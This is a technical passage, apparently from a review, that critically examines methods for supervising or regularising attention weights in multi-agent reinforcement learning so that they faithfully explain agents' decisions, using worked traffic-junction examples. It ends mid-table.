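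Human attention can also serve as a reference without being a training target. Guo and colleagues compared agents' attention with human attention in the frames just before the agents lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less human-like than usual in these frames, which suggests that they had missed important objects, such as an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, it was more human-like than usual, so the agents seem to have attended to the right objects but chosen the wrong move. The comparison can distinguish these two kinds of failure only if the agents aren't trained to match human attention, because that training would make their attention look right in both cases.

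## Attention targets taken from estimated causal influence

A program can also compute attention targets from the agents' own networks. It changes one input, measures how much a decision changes, and uses the result as a label. This needs no annotator and could in principle make attention faithful, because the label is an estimate of influence. How well this works depends on which network supplies the estimate and what the program changes.

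### Learning whom to ask

*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) presents I2C, a method in which an agent can request information from any teammate in its view, and the teammate replies with an encoding of its own observation. Before sending a request, the agent runs a small network that takes its own observation and the teammate's identity and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is used to decide whether to ask that teammate. I2C trains this network on labels that come from estimated influence, though the yes/no choice it supervises is simpler than softmax weights.

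The estimate uses the centralised critic, $Q(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o})$, which receives every agent's action and observation. The program first fixes the other agents' actions, sampled from their current policies, and turns the critic's estimates for agent *i*'s possible actions into probabilities:

$$P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}))}{\sum_{a'_i} \exp(\beta\, Q(a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}))}$$

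Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ are the actions of everyone except *i*, and $\beta$ is a temperature setting. A larger $\beta$ puts more of the probability on the best action. The program then repeats the calculation without fixing teammate *j*'s action, by summing over everything *j* could do:

$$P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o}) = \sum_{a_j} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a_i, a_j, \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o}))}{\sum_{a'_i, a'_j} \exp(\beta\, Q(a'_i, a'_j, \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o}))}$$

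The influence of *j* on *i* is the KL divergence from the second distribution to the first:

$$\mathcal{I}_i^j = D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}) \,\big\|\, P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o})\big]$$

Suppose cars *i* and *j* meet at a junction, and each can go or wait. With $\beta = 1$, the critic's estimates might give these results:

| | *j* goes | *j* waits | *j*'s action not fixed |
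|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value if *i* goes | −3 | 2 | |
| Q-value if *i* waits | 1 | 0 | |
| Probability that *i* goes | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Influence of *j* on *i*, in nats | 1.00 | 0.12 | |

(KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.) If *j* goes, *i* should almost certainly wait, which is very different from what *i* would do without information about *j*. If *j* waits, *i* should probably go, as it would have done without that information.

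The last column depends on the critic, not on how *j* usually behaves. These Q-values imply a 25% chance that *j* goes. If *j* went 99% of the time, the measure that Jaques and colleagues use would put *j*'s influence at about 0.002 when it goes, while I2C would still put it at 1.00.

To get a label, Ding and colleagues compare the influence with a threshold $\delta$. The label $y$ is 1 if the influence is at least $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. The gate's output $b$ then learns to predict the label through binary cross-entropy:

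$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, y \log b + (1 - y) \log (1 - b) \,\big]$$

The paper prints this loss with a plus sign in front of $y \log b$. Minimising that version would train the gate to stay closed to influential teammates, so the plus sign must be a mistake.

With $\delta = 0.5$, the label at the junction is 1 if *j* goes and 0 if *j* waits. But the gate's only input is *i*'s observation, which is the same in both cases. If *j* goes 30% of the time in this situation, the output that minimises the loss is 0.3, so a car that asks only when the output is above 0.5 would never ask.

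The car would lose a lot by not asking. Without information about *j*, its best choice is to go, with an expected value of 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.5. If it knew what *j* was about to do, it would wait when *j* goes and go when *j* waits, for an expected value of 1.7. Averaging the influence over *j*'s possible actions would at least give one label per situation, but the average here is 0.38, so the car would still need a lower threshold.

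The scale of the influence also depends on $\beta$. Ding and colleagues used $\beta = 10$, which would change the two figures at the junction to about 10 and 0.00005. They therefore set $\delta$ as a percentile of the influence values in the training data and chose the percentile that gave the best results.

### What the gate achieved

In the cooperative navigation task, seven agents try to occupy seven landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees its three nearest teammates and three nearest landmarks. Ding and colleagues compared I2C with versions of it that differ only in whom the agents ask, and with MADDPG, a standard actor-critic method without communication. The figures are averages over 100 test runs.

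| Method | Landmarks occupied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| I2C | 6.13 ± 1.26 | −0.73 |
| Always ask everyone in view | 4.69 ± 1.31 | −1.08 |
| Ask at random | 4.79 ± 1.30 | −1.30 |
| No communication (MADDPG) | 4.25 ± 2.01 | −1.26 |

Agents that asked at random communicated about as much as I2C agents, so I2C's advantage must come from whom its agents ask or when. Ding and colleagues conclude that the influence estimate captures when communication is necessary. That may be right, but timing alone could explain part of the result. I2C agents asked more than 80% of the teammates they saw early in an episode, while they were settling who would take which landmark, and only about 10% by the end. Random requests don't follow this pattern. Comparing I2C with a simple rule such as "ask everyone for the first ten steps" would have been a harder test.

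In the predator-prey task, seven predators chase three faster prey. I2C scored −0.83, compared with −0.88 when predators sent every possible request and −0.98 without communication. I2C agents sent about 48% of the possible requests. The smaller advantage makes sense because predators closing in on prey need to keep exchanging information, so they can leave out less communication.

The third task is a traffic junction where each car sees only its own cell and either brakes or moves forward. Here Ding and colleagues added the gate to TarMAC, an earlier method in which all agents broadcast messages and receivers weight them by attention. An episode succeeds if no cars collide.

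| Method | One junction | Four junctions |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC with the I2C gate | 97.92% | 92.17% |
| TarMAC | 97.60% | 89.24% |
| No communication | 79.19% | 48.10% |

The gate cut communication by about 34% with one junction and 37% with four. Cars requested messages mostly when approaching or crossing a junction, which is easy to understand. But in this task the gate decides whether to request messages from all the other cars at once, and its label comes from the joint effect of those messages. So the gate can show when a car requested information, but not which other cars influenced its decision.

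The threshold in the traffic task was the 95th percentile, so only about 5% of the training samples can have had a positive label, yet the cars kept roughly two-thirds of their communication. This could be because the cut-off on the gate's output was low, or because the situations the cars met later differed from the training data. Either way, an open gate in this experiment is weak evidence that the estimated influence was high.

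Ding and colleagues also varied the threshold $\delta$ in cooperative navigation. Reward rose as they lowered it from the 90th to the 70th percentile, then fell at the 50th. Choosing $\delta$ by reward is sensible for performance, but it means that "influential" has no fixed meaning in I2C. A teammate with the same estimated influence could get either label, depending on which threshold earned more reward.

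### Influence in the critic and influence on the actor

I2C derives its labels from the critic's estimates, but a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. The actor never receives *j*'s action, and it receives *j*'s observation only if the agent requests it. The influence score therefore estimates how much knowing *j*'s action would change the choice of an agent that had all the critic's information and acted on the critic's estimates.

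Suppose car *i*'s actor has learned to wait at every junction. Then *j* has no causal influence on it, but the critic's score is still 1.00 whenever *j* goes. Conversely, an actor may brake whenever a certain teammate is nearby, because of a habit learned early in training, even though that teammate doesn't affect the critic's estimates.

The training procedure can widen this gap. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues trained the system in two phases, which they found made learning faster. They first trained the gate on data from a team that had already learned with another centralised method, then fixed the gate and trained the rest of the system from scratch. The gate's labels therefore describe influence in the earlier team, whose agents may have solved the task differently.

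I2C narrows the gap with an extra loss, which Ding and colleagues call correlation regularisation. It pulls the actor's action probabilities towards the critic-based distribution $P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o})$ and is meant to make the actor infer teammates' actions from those teammates' observations. Without this loss, agents occupied 5.85 landmarks instead of 6.13, a small difference given that each figure has a spread of more than 1. The actor also can't fully match the target unless the replies it gets are enough to predict its teammates' actions.

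A critic-based label has an advantage for deciding whom to ask, because it can identify information that the actor needs but doesn't yet use. It is a poor substitute for an intervention on the actor when the goal is to explain what the actor did. Ding and colleagues evaluated I2C by reward and the amount of communication and report no such intervention, so it is unknown how much the labels differ from what an intervention would show.

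### Estimating influence on the network that acts

Ma, Luo and Pan (2021), in *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, instead estimate influence with the network that chooses the agent's actions. They object that I2C needs every agent's observations and actions, and that a good threshold varies from problem to problem. Their agents move across a grid towards individual goals. An agent computes its preferred move twice, once with neighbour *j* in its observation and once with *j*'s cell made to look empty, and asks *j* only if the two moves differ.

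This rule needs neither a threshold nor a critic with global information. For the braking car, it would select only B, the one teammate whose removal would make the car drive on. An observation with a teammate erased also looks like an ordinary one with an empty cell, so the network is less likely to receive an input unlike those in training.

In a 40-by-40 grid with 64 agents, the rule led to about 1,811 exchanges on average. A version in which agents always asked their two nearest neighbours led to 19,490 exchanges and had a lower success rate. Proximity is evidently a poor guide to which teammates matter. *PC2P* (2026), a later path-finding method, uses the same rule to select communication partners.

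The rule is a coarse measure of influence. If a neighbour changes the probability of a move from 0.51 to 0.49, the preferred move may change, and the neighbour then counts as influential. A neighbour that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.55 counts as irrelevant, because the preferred move stays the same. The rule also tests the effect of seeing *j*, before any message arrives, so it can't show whether *j*'s reply affected the final move. The rule is built into the system, so no network learns to match it, and the agents' attention over the replies they receive is trained only by reward.

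Some methods train the acting policy to be influenced. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) adds a loss that increases the KL divergence between a receiver's action probabilities with and without a message. This loss trains the receiver's own policy, but it increases influence whether or not that influence is useful. The policy could also reduce the loss by behaving strangely when no message arrives.

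Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that strong influence can harm a team, for example when one predator forces another off a good route. To include delayed effects, MAGIC uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps with an agent's real action and with alternatives, then compares what happens to the agent's teammates. The agent earns extra reward for influence, but less when the team's prospects get worse. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, likewise combines an agent's influence on others with its benefit to the team.

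This filter makes sense for a reward but would be a mistake in an attention target meant to explain decisions. If B's erratic driving makes the car brake when it shouldn't, the explanation should point to B, even though B's influence was harmful.

### Supervising the effect of a whole attention map

Research on graph networks comes closer to supervised attention in one respect, because its causal losses act on softmax weights. *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces CSA, a method for classifying the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. The task has no agents or actions, and every training example has a correct answer.

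CSA computes the network's prediction twice, once with its learned attention weights $\alpha$ and once with replacement weights $\tilde{\alpha}$. The difference is the causal effect of the attention map on the prediction. The method then adds a loss that trains this difference to point to the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(Y(\alpha) - Y(\tilde{\alpha}),\; y\big)$$

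CE is the cross-entropy and $Y$ is the vector of class scores. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the attention weights with random weights, weights that make each node attend only to itself, and weights from an earlier stage of training. They chose these replacements for how well they improved attention, rather than to get the most accurate estimate of its causal effect.

The CSA loss has no target for any single attention weight. The braking car's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 0.52, and equal weights would give 0.87, so the effect of the attention map on the sum is −0.35. Weights of 0, 0.013 and 0.987 also give a sum of 0.52, and therefore the same effect. The CSA loss is identical for both maps, although A has most of the attention in the first and none in the second.

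The gradients also show that CSA can push attention more strongly towards helpful inputs but can't correct a weight that doesn't match its input's influence. The replacement weights don't depend on the attention scores $e_j$, so for a single layer whose output is the weighted sum, the gradient of the CSA loss with respect to $e_j$ is $\alpha_j\, g \cdot (v_j - z)$, where $g$ is now the gradient of this loss with respect to $z$. Ordinary training gives a gradient of the same form.

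CSA also changes the value vectors. The gradient on $v_j$ is $(\alpha_j - \tilde{\alpha}_j)\, g$, so training pushes the value vectors of inputs with more weight than in the replacement map in the opposite direction from those with less. With equal replacement weights, the car's factors are 0.37 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.23 for C. If braking is correct, training raises A's value and lowers B's, although teammate B made the car brake. This may eventually make the weights more accurate by changing what the car relies on, because A's value becomes more important.

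The improvements in accuracy are mostly modest. On the citation network Cora, CSA raised the accuracy of a standard graph attention network from 86.2% to 87.9% with its best replacement, while random replacement made no difference. On Texas, a small network of web pages, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 58.2%, with a spread of about 5 points. This larger gain came on a dataset where attending to neighbours reduced accuracy, since a network that ignored the links scored 81.3%.

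Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, applied CSA to recognising emotion in faces. Their network attends to 256 image patches, and they wanted it to focus on parts of the face that show emotion rather than features that identify the person. They drew the replacement weights at random.

They expected these random maps to range from poor to informative. But with 256 patches, such random weights are always spread widely. Even the largest is typically only about 4%, so the comparison is roughly between the learned map and a noisy average over the whole face.

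Their combined score is the sum of the results on three recognition tasks. Adding CSA raised it from 0.86 to 0.90 with one image network and from 1.13 to 1.16 with another. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.10 to 0.16 on either side of these scores, so the gains could be due to chance. The score also measures only the predictions, so it can't show whether a high attention weight on the mouth means that the mouth affected the prediction.

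### A causal target for each weight

Wu, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *Causally-Guided Regularization of Graph Attention Improves Generalizability*, did train individual attention weights towards individual effects. Their method, CAR, also classifies nodes. During training it deletes one incoming edge of a node at a time and compares the prediction loss before and after. The target for the edge from neighbour *j* is

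$$c_j = \sigma\big(\rho_j^{\,d} - 1\big), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\text{loss without } j}{\text{loss with } j}$$

Here $d$ is the node's number of neighbours and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A second loss pulls the attention weight towards $c_j$. Wu and colleagues report that the exponent $d$ improved their results, but they have no rigorous explanation for it. CAR consistently improved accuracy across eight datasets, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

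The braking car example shows what such targets look like. Suppose braking is the correct answer and $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function.

| Teammate | Attention weight | Probability of braking without this teammate | CAR target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | over 0.99 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The targets correctly give B the highest value, so this loss would push the car's attention in the right direction. But the targets add up to 1.75, and softmax weights must add up to 1. A neighbour with no effect gets a target of 0.5, so ten such neighbours would have targets adding up to 5, and no target can fall below 0.27. At best, the weights can reflect the order of the targets, and a reader couldn't treat a weight as the size of an effect.

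The order of the targets doesn't quite match the order of influence either. C has a higher target than A, although removing C changes almost nothing and removing A makes the car noticeably more likely to brake. CAR measures whether an input helps the network reach the correct answer, which here is to brake, so A's influence counts against it. Reinforcement learning usually has no correct action to compare with, so a designer would need another measure. A natural choice would be the change in the policy's action probabilities, which would count helpful and harmful influence alike.

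### Computing the weights from influence

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use that kind of measure in teams of up to 400 agents. With so many agents, a policy can't easily take in each neighbour separately. Mean-field methods replace the neighbours with a single imaginary one, whose action is the average of what they all just did. Causal Mean Field gives the neighbours different weights in this average, according to how much each would change the policy if the imaginary neighbour acted exactly as that neighbour did:

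$$T_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_i(\cdot \mid s, \bar{a}) \,\big\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid s, a_k)\big], \qquad w_k = \frac{T_k + \varepsilon}{\sum_m (T_m + \varepsilon)}$$

The plain average action is $\bar{a}$, and $a_k$ is the action of neighbour *k*. The small number $\varepsilon$ smooths the weights and makes them equal when no neighbour has any influence. The policy then acts on the weighted average. The formula gives the weights directly, so the method needs no supervision loss. The same policy supplies the influence estimate and chooses the action.

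Ma, Pu and colleagues tested this method in battles between two teams. Agents trained with it in 64-a-side battles almost always beat ordinary mean-field agents trained with 100 a side, and won 32% of battles against agents trained with 400 a side. They also beat a version that computed its weights by attention. Random weights did worse than a plain average, so the influence estimates must contain useful information.

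The weights are less informative about individual neighbours than they seem, because $T_k$ depends on neighbour *k* only through its action. Two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight, even if one is adjacent and the other is far away. Ma, Pu and colleagues show a battle scene in which agents in the fighting have high weights, as do some at the far edge of the front line. They explain the high weights at the edge by those agents' position for attacking from the side. Under the printed formula, position can affect an agent's weight only if it changes the agent's action.

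The method also gives more weight to a neighbour that acts differently from the rest. Suppose the Q-values from the junction example vary in proportion to the share of cars that go, and that of three neighbouring cars, A goes while B and C wait. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, A gets a weight of 0.60 and the others get 0.20 each. The deciding car's probability of going is then 0.16, compared with 0.50 under the plain average. This seems sensible because A is the neighbour that poses the danger.

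If B also goes, C is the odd one out and gets a weight of 0.85, which raises the car's probability of going to 0.76. The car is now much more likely to enter the junction because a second car has entered it. Training on weighted averages would presumably correct this bad behaviour by changing the Q-values, but a weight of 0.85 on C would still mainly show that C was in the minority.

### Targets that depend on the attention they train

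None of these methods trains softmax weights over teammates to match measured influence on the acting policy. A designer could try this by zeroing each teammate's contribution, measuring the change in the weighted sum and rescaling the changes to add up to 1. For the braking car, the contributions of 0.07, 0.40 and 0.05 would give targets of about 0.13 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.10 for C. These targets describe the car's decision much better than its attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

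But matching the car's attention to these targets changes its decision. If the values stay the same, the weighted sum rises from 0.52 to 1.60, and B accounts for 96% of it. New targets would raise B's weight again, and repeating the process would end with all the attention on B. The car would also become almost certain to brake, even though the loss doesn't measure whether braking is right.

A teammate's contribution is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so the weights can equal the shares of the contributions only if all the teammates that receive attention have value vectors of the same length. A designer could enforce this, which would make each weight proportional to the size of its contribution, but the later layers could still respond more strongly to some contributions than to others.

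The designer could instead take the targets from a frozen copy of the policy. The targets would then stop changing, but they would describe the copy's decisions. A researcher would have to repeat the interventions on the newly trained policy to find out whether the targets also described its decisions.

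## Shaping attention without labels

A designer without a reliable attention target can still penalise a general property of the attention weights, such as being spread over too many teammates. This is regularisation rather than supervised attention, because the added loss doesn't specify which teammate should get the weight. Kailas and colleagues tried it on teams of agents and measured the quality of the resulting explanations, which the work on attention targets has not done for teams.

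### A penalty on spread-out attention

Kailas and colleagues trained their agents with a multi-agent version of PPO and added the attention entropy to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda H(\alpha)$$

The gradient of the entropy $H$ with respect to the attention scores is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial e_j} = -\alpha_j(\log \alpha_j + H)$$

Minimising entropy therefore raises the score of any input whose weight is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. The braking car's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on teammates A, B and C give an entropy of 0.80, so $e^{-H}$ is 0.45. The entropy's gradient with respect to the scores is −0.31 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.15 for C. The penalty raises A's score because A already has the most attention, and lowers B's, although B made the car brake. If braking was right, the reward gradient from the earlier example opposes this, but A's score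 still rises when $\lambda$ is above 0.94.

If the penalty reduced the entropy to zero and the values stayed the same, A would have all the weight. The weighted sum would fall from 0.52 to 0.1, and the probability of braking from 0.90 to 0.12. The weights would then describe the decision correctly, since only A would affect it, but the car would probably drive on when it should brake. An entropy penalty can make weights more faithful by making the policy depend on fewer inputs, but only the reward can make the policy depend on the right ones.

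### What happened to the explanations

The experiments covered three simulated tasks with teams of three, four and five agents. The agents couldn't sense each other, so they had to communicate. In Navigation, each agent moves to its own goal without colliding. In Passage, the team goes through a narrow gap in a wall and regroups on the other side. In Discovery, the agents search for a landmark that at least two of them must reach together. Kailas and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in Navigation and 50 in the other tasks, and report no results for other values. They tuned the remaining settings for agents without the penalty, which avoids favouring their method.

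The researchers compared three ways of explaining the trained policies. The simplest uses the attention weights as the strength of each connection between agents. GNNExplainer searches for the strengths, between 0 and 1, that best preserve the information about the policy's output. GraphMask, which can only keep or drop a connection, looks for the smallest set of connections that keeps the output nearly unchanged. They ran 50 episodes per condition and scored the explanations on delta fidelity, which combines necessity and sufficiency, and on unfaithfulness.

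Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the best delta fidelity, followed by the attention weights and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, the attention weights were slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size and slightly worse in the other four. With the penalty, the attention weights beat GNNExplainer on both scores in all nine combinations. Some of GNNExplainer's scores improved and others got worse. GraphMask became less unfaithful, but its delta fidelity didn't clearly improve.

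Kailas and colleagues also tested trained Navigation agents in teams with up to three extra members. The attention weights still scored better with the penalty than without it, but their lead over GNNExplainer shrank as the team grew, and sometimes GNNExplainer did better. The researchers suggest that the penalty has less effect in team sizes the agents never trained in.

### The cost in performance

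Kailas and colleagues report "little to no degradation in task performance". Their averages fit that description in most conditions, but some changed a good deal:

| Task and team size | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 5 agents | Success rate | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.90 ± 0.30 |
| | Steps to finish | 201 ± 116 | 176 ± 104 |
| Passage, 4 agents | Success rate | 0.69 ± 0.3 | 1.0 ± 0.02 |
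| | Reward | 44.5 ± 17.3 | 32.1 ± 27.1 |
| | Episodes without a collision between agents | 0.58 ± 0.50 | 0.32 ± 0.50 |
| Discovery, 4 agents | Success rate | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.22 |
| | Steps to finish | 95 ± 103 | 135 ± 121 |

In Passage, success is the share of agents that reach their goals. With the penalty, all four agents nearly always reached them, but they collided in more episodes, which may be why the reward fell. With three agents, collisions became rarer. Success rose in four of the nine combinations, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Reward was lower in seven and the teams took longer in seven, though often only slightly.

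The spreads are large because episodes vary a lot, and how much they matter depends on the number of episodes. If each Discovery figure came from 50 episodes, the 40 extra steps would be about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, which could still be chance. But 50 episodes cannot give a success rate of 0.99, because each episode changes the rate by 0.02. Some of the printed completion times, such as 45.445 steps, would fit 200 episodes. With 200 episodes, the 40 extra steps would be 3.5 times the standard error, and the fall in reward in Passage would be more than 5 times its standard error.

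Testing on more episodes would still measure only the particular policies that the researchers trained. Training the same method twice can produce noticeably different agents, and the researchers don't report how many times they trained with each method. Both the gains and the losses might therefore be luck. This includes the gain for agents that trained in Navigation teams of five and then played in teams of eight, where success rose from 0.20 without the penalty to 0.45 with it.

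### Lower entropy doesn't always separate the explanation from the rest

Kailas and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the better explanations. For one agent, the distance between the explanation graph (strengths $\alpha_j$) and its complement (strengths $1 - \alpha_j$) is

$$D = \sum_j |\alpha_j - (1 - \alpha_j)| = \sum_j |2\alpha_j - 1|$$

They prove that equal weights give the smallest possible distance and the highest entropy, and that putting all the weight on one input gives a larger distance. They conclude that lowering entropy increases the distance, but two measures can agree at these extremes and still disagree in between.

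Suppose an agent has *N* inputs, including itself. While no weight is above one half, every term equals $1 - 2\alpha_j$, and because the weights add up to 1, the total is always $N - 2$. Once the largest weight $m$ exceeds one half, its term becomes $2m - 1$ and the total is $N - 4 + 4m$. So the separation depends on the largest weight alone, and only when that weight is above one half. For five agents:

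| Attention weights | Entropy | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that goes from equal weights to attending equally to two inputs cuts its entropy by more than half, but its separation doesn't change. An agent that needs information from two teammates could easily end up with this pattern, which is much easier to read than equal weights. Going from the third row to the second lowers both entropy and separation.

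Kailas and colleagues note that the gradient of the separation is zero near equal weights, and give this as a reason to minimise entropy instead. The flat region is much larger than they suggest, since it includes every case where no weight exceeds one half. The entropy gradient is also zero at exactly equal weights, but it becomes non-zero as soon as the weights differ.

A larger separation wouldn't guarantee a better explanation. The formula includes neither the value vectors nor the action, so the separation is the same whether the braking car puts all its attention weight on A or on B. Kailas and colleagues present the claim that larger separation improves explanations as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

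### How much of the gain comes from sharpness alone

The fidelity scores might also rise just because the weights are sharper. Kailas and colleagues built their system with PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph networks. Its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer* uses the raw attention weights as connection strengths. An error trace in *AssertionError when calling pytorch geometrics GNNexplainer*, a forum post, indicates that the library computes the messages before applying these strengths. Each message already includes its attention weight by then, so the explanation keeps $\alpha_j^2 v_j$ of each input and the complement keeps $\alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j)v_j$.

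Suppose every input has the same value vector $v$. The weighted sum is then $v$ however the agent divides its attention, so the weights make no difference to the action. Let $S = \sum_j \alpha_j^2$. The explanation produces $Sv$ and the complement $(1 - S)v$. If the output is simply proportional to the sum, then in units of the original output:

$$\text{Fid}_{+} = S, \qquad \text{Fid}_{-} = 1 - S, \qquad \text{Fid}_{+} - \text{Fid}_{-} = 2S - 1$$

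With five inputs, delta fidelity is −0.6 for equal weights, 0 for two weights of 0.5, and 1 for a single weight of 1. The score rises from poor to perfect as attention concentrates on fewer inputs, even though attention never affects the action. Unfaithfulness also improves, because the explanation's output gets closer to the original.

This could account for some of the change in ranking. An agent that attends equally to five inputs gives each a strength of 0.2, so the explanation retains only a fifth of each message. GNNExplainer doesn't have this disadvantage, because its strengths don't have to add up to 1, so several can be close to 1 at once. The entropy penalty removes the disadvantage from the attention weights. GNNExplainer has much less to gain from the penalty, which fits its mixed results. The shrinking lead in larger teams also fits, if attention spreads out when there are more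 agents.

The size of this effect in the experiments is unknown. Real value vectors differ, and the later layers are not linear. If the evaluation rescaled the weights to add up to 1 again, all three scores in the example would be 0 at any level of sharpness. A replacement test also avoids the problem. In the example, swapping one message for another would change nothing, however sharp the weights are.

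An agent's attention to itself further complicates the scores. Each agent is one of its own inputs, and in the printed equations its own observation affects its action only through the weighted sum. If it put all its weight on a teammate, it would have no information about its own position or goal. The Navigation agents mostly reached their goals, so they must have kept some weight on themselves. But an agent that put all its weight on itself would have zero entropy and maximum separation while ignoring every other agent.

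Those equations include this weight in the explanation. Removing an agent's own position and goal would probably change its action a lot, so a large weight on itself could produce high fidelity without revealing much about its teammates. The library's code may treat this weight differently, because it discards attention weights beyond the list of connections it receives, and the discarded weights could include an agent's link to itself. Leaving each agent's own observation intact and scoring only the weights on others would be more informative.

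*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that researchers use fidelity scores because they rarely have a correct explanation to compare against. A simulator can supply one. In a task like Rover-Tower, where each rover needs messages from one known tower, researchers could check whether the entropy penalty concentrates attention on that tower or on whichever tower happened to get the most attention early in training.

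The results also apply only to policies with a single attention layer. With several layers, information from one agent can reach another through a third. PyTorch Geometric's explainer by default takes the largest weight over layers and heads. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), which studies graph networks outside reinforcement learning, reports much better attributions from a method that follows these indirect paths than from a naive reading of the weights.

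### Training on the explanation score

*Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* describes AE-MAPPO, a mobile-network controller. Its three agents each manage one "slice", a virtual network for one type of service, and they share out power, bandwidth and computing capacity. The system's explanation score gives a weight of 0.3 to sparsity, 0.3 to consistency across similar states, and 0.4 to the correlation between attention and utility gradients.

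AE-MAPPO includes this score in the agents' reward and also gives each of the score's three components its own term in the loss. The sparsity term serves the same purpose as the entropy penalty of Kailas and colleagues. The correlation term is closer to supervised attention, because the utility gradients act as a kind of computed target, though not one based on the policy's action.

A combined score can rise while attention moves to the wrong input. Suppose the utility in the braking example is eight times as sensitive to B as to A or C. If the car moved all its attention to A, sparsity would rise from 0.27 to 1, and the correlation would fall from −0.36 to −0.50. The total score, excluding consistency, would rise by 0.16. Putting all the attention on B would score higher still, but training that improves the score in small steps may never reach that allocation, for the same reason that the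 entropy penalty favours A.

The paper reports 89% "explainability" for AE-MAPPO, compared with 15% for ordinary multi-agent PPO, but never defines the percentage. If it comes from the training score, a high value shows mainly that training succeeded, and it would be unclear how to score an ordinary policy with no attention weights. AE-MAPPO's overall performance is 94.2%, 5.8 points below a standard reinforcement learning controller. The paper attributes this gap to cases where the attention constraints rule out some unintuitive allocations, so making the policy explainable may have reduced its performance.

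Its main example is a sudden delay in a slice for urgent traffic. One attention module gives a weight of 0.89 to an overflowing buffer, and another gives 0.76 to interference from the video slice. The controller moves power and bandwidth from video to urgent traffic, and the delay falls from 1.15 to 0.98 milliseconds. The explanation sounds right, but the paper reports no test of whether the controller still takes resources from video when the interference is removed. The paper calls the explanations faithful because the same weights help select the action, the argument that Jacovi and Goldberg reject as insufficient.

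### Masks trained after the policy

An earlier method also needs no labels but leaves the policy alone. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents to play Atari games and drive a simulated car, then froze their policies. A second network, SSINet, learned from 50,000 of each agent's decisions to produce a mask $m$, which gives every pixel of the image $s$ a number between 0 and 1. For each image, its loss is

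$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi(m \odot s) - \pi(s) \right\rVert^2 + c \left\lVert m \right\rVert_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the policy's output the same on the masked image, and the second keeps the mask small. Increasing $c$ shrinks the mask to the pixels that matter most, which in the driving task were the inner edges of the lane markings.

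Because the policy is frozen, training the mask can't make it play worse or change what it relies on, but the masked policy can still behave differently from the original. On nine of ten driving maps, the masked policy earned more reward, probably because the mask also removed distractions. Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign of a good mask, but it is a reason to doubt the mask as an explanation, since a mask that only showed what the policy used would have left the reward about the same.

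They also trained new agents that could see only the pixels inside a mask. In the racing game Enduro, these agents scored 2,755 with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with masks from a method that perturbs the image and 820 with masks from gradients. This shows that SSINet's masks contain what an agent needs to play well, but not that the original agent used the same information.

A designer could adapt SSINet to a team by freezing the policy and masking messages instead of pixels. Redundant messages would be a problem here too. If two teammates report the same lorry, the smallest mask needs only one of their messages and could leave out the other.

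## When attention matches its targets but the decision depends on something else

A policy with near-zero attention loss can still choose actions for reasons that its attention weights don't show. The action also depends on the value vectors, the later layers, the agent's memory and any information that bypasses attention. Designers can close some of these gaps by changing the network, but usually with trade-offs.

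### Large weights on small values

Suppose supervision has trained the braking car to give teammate B most of its attention, as the target requires:

| Teammate | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Probability of braking with this contribution set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
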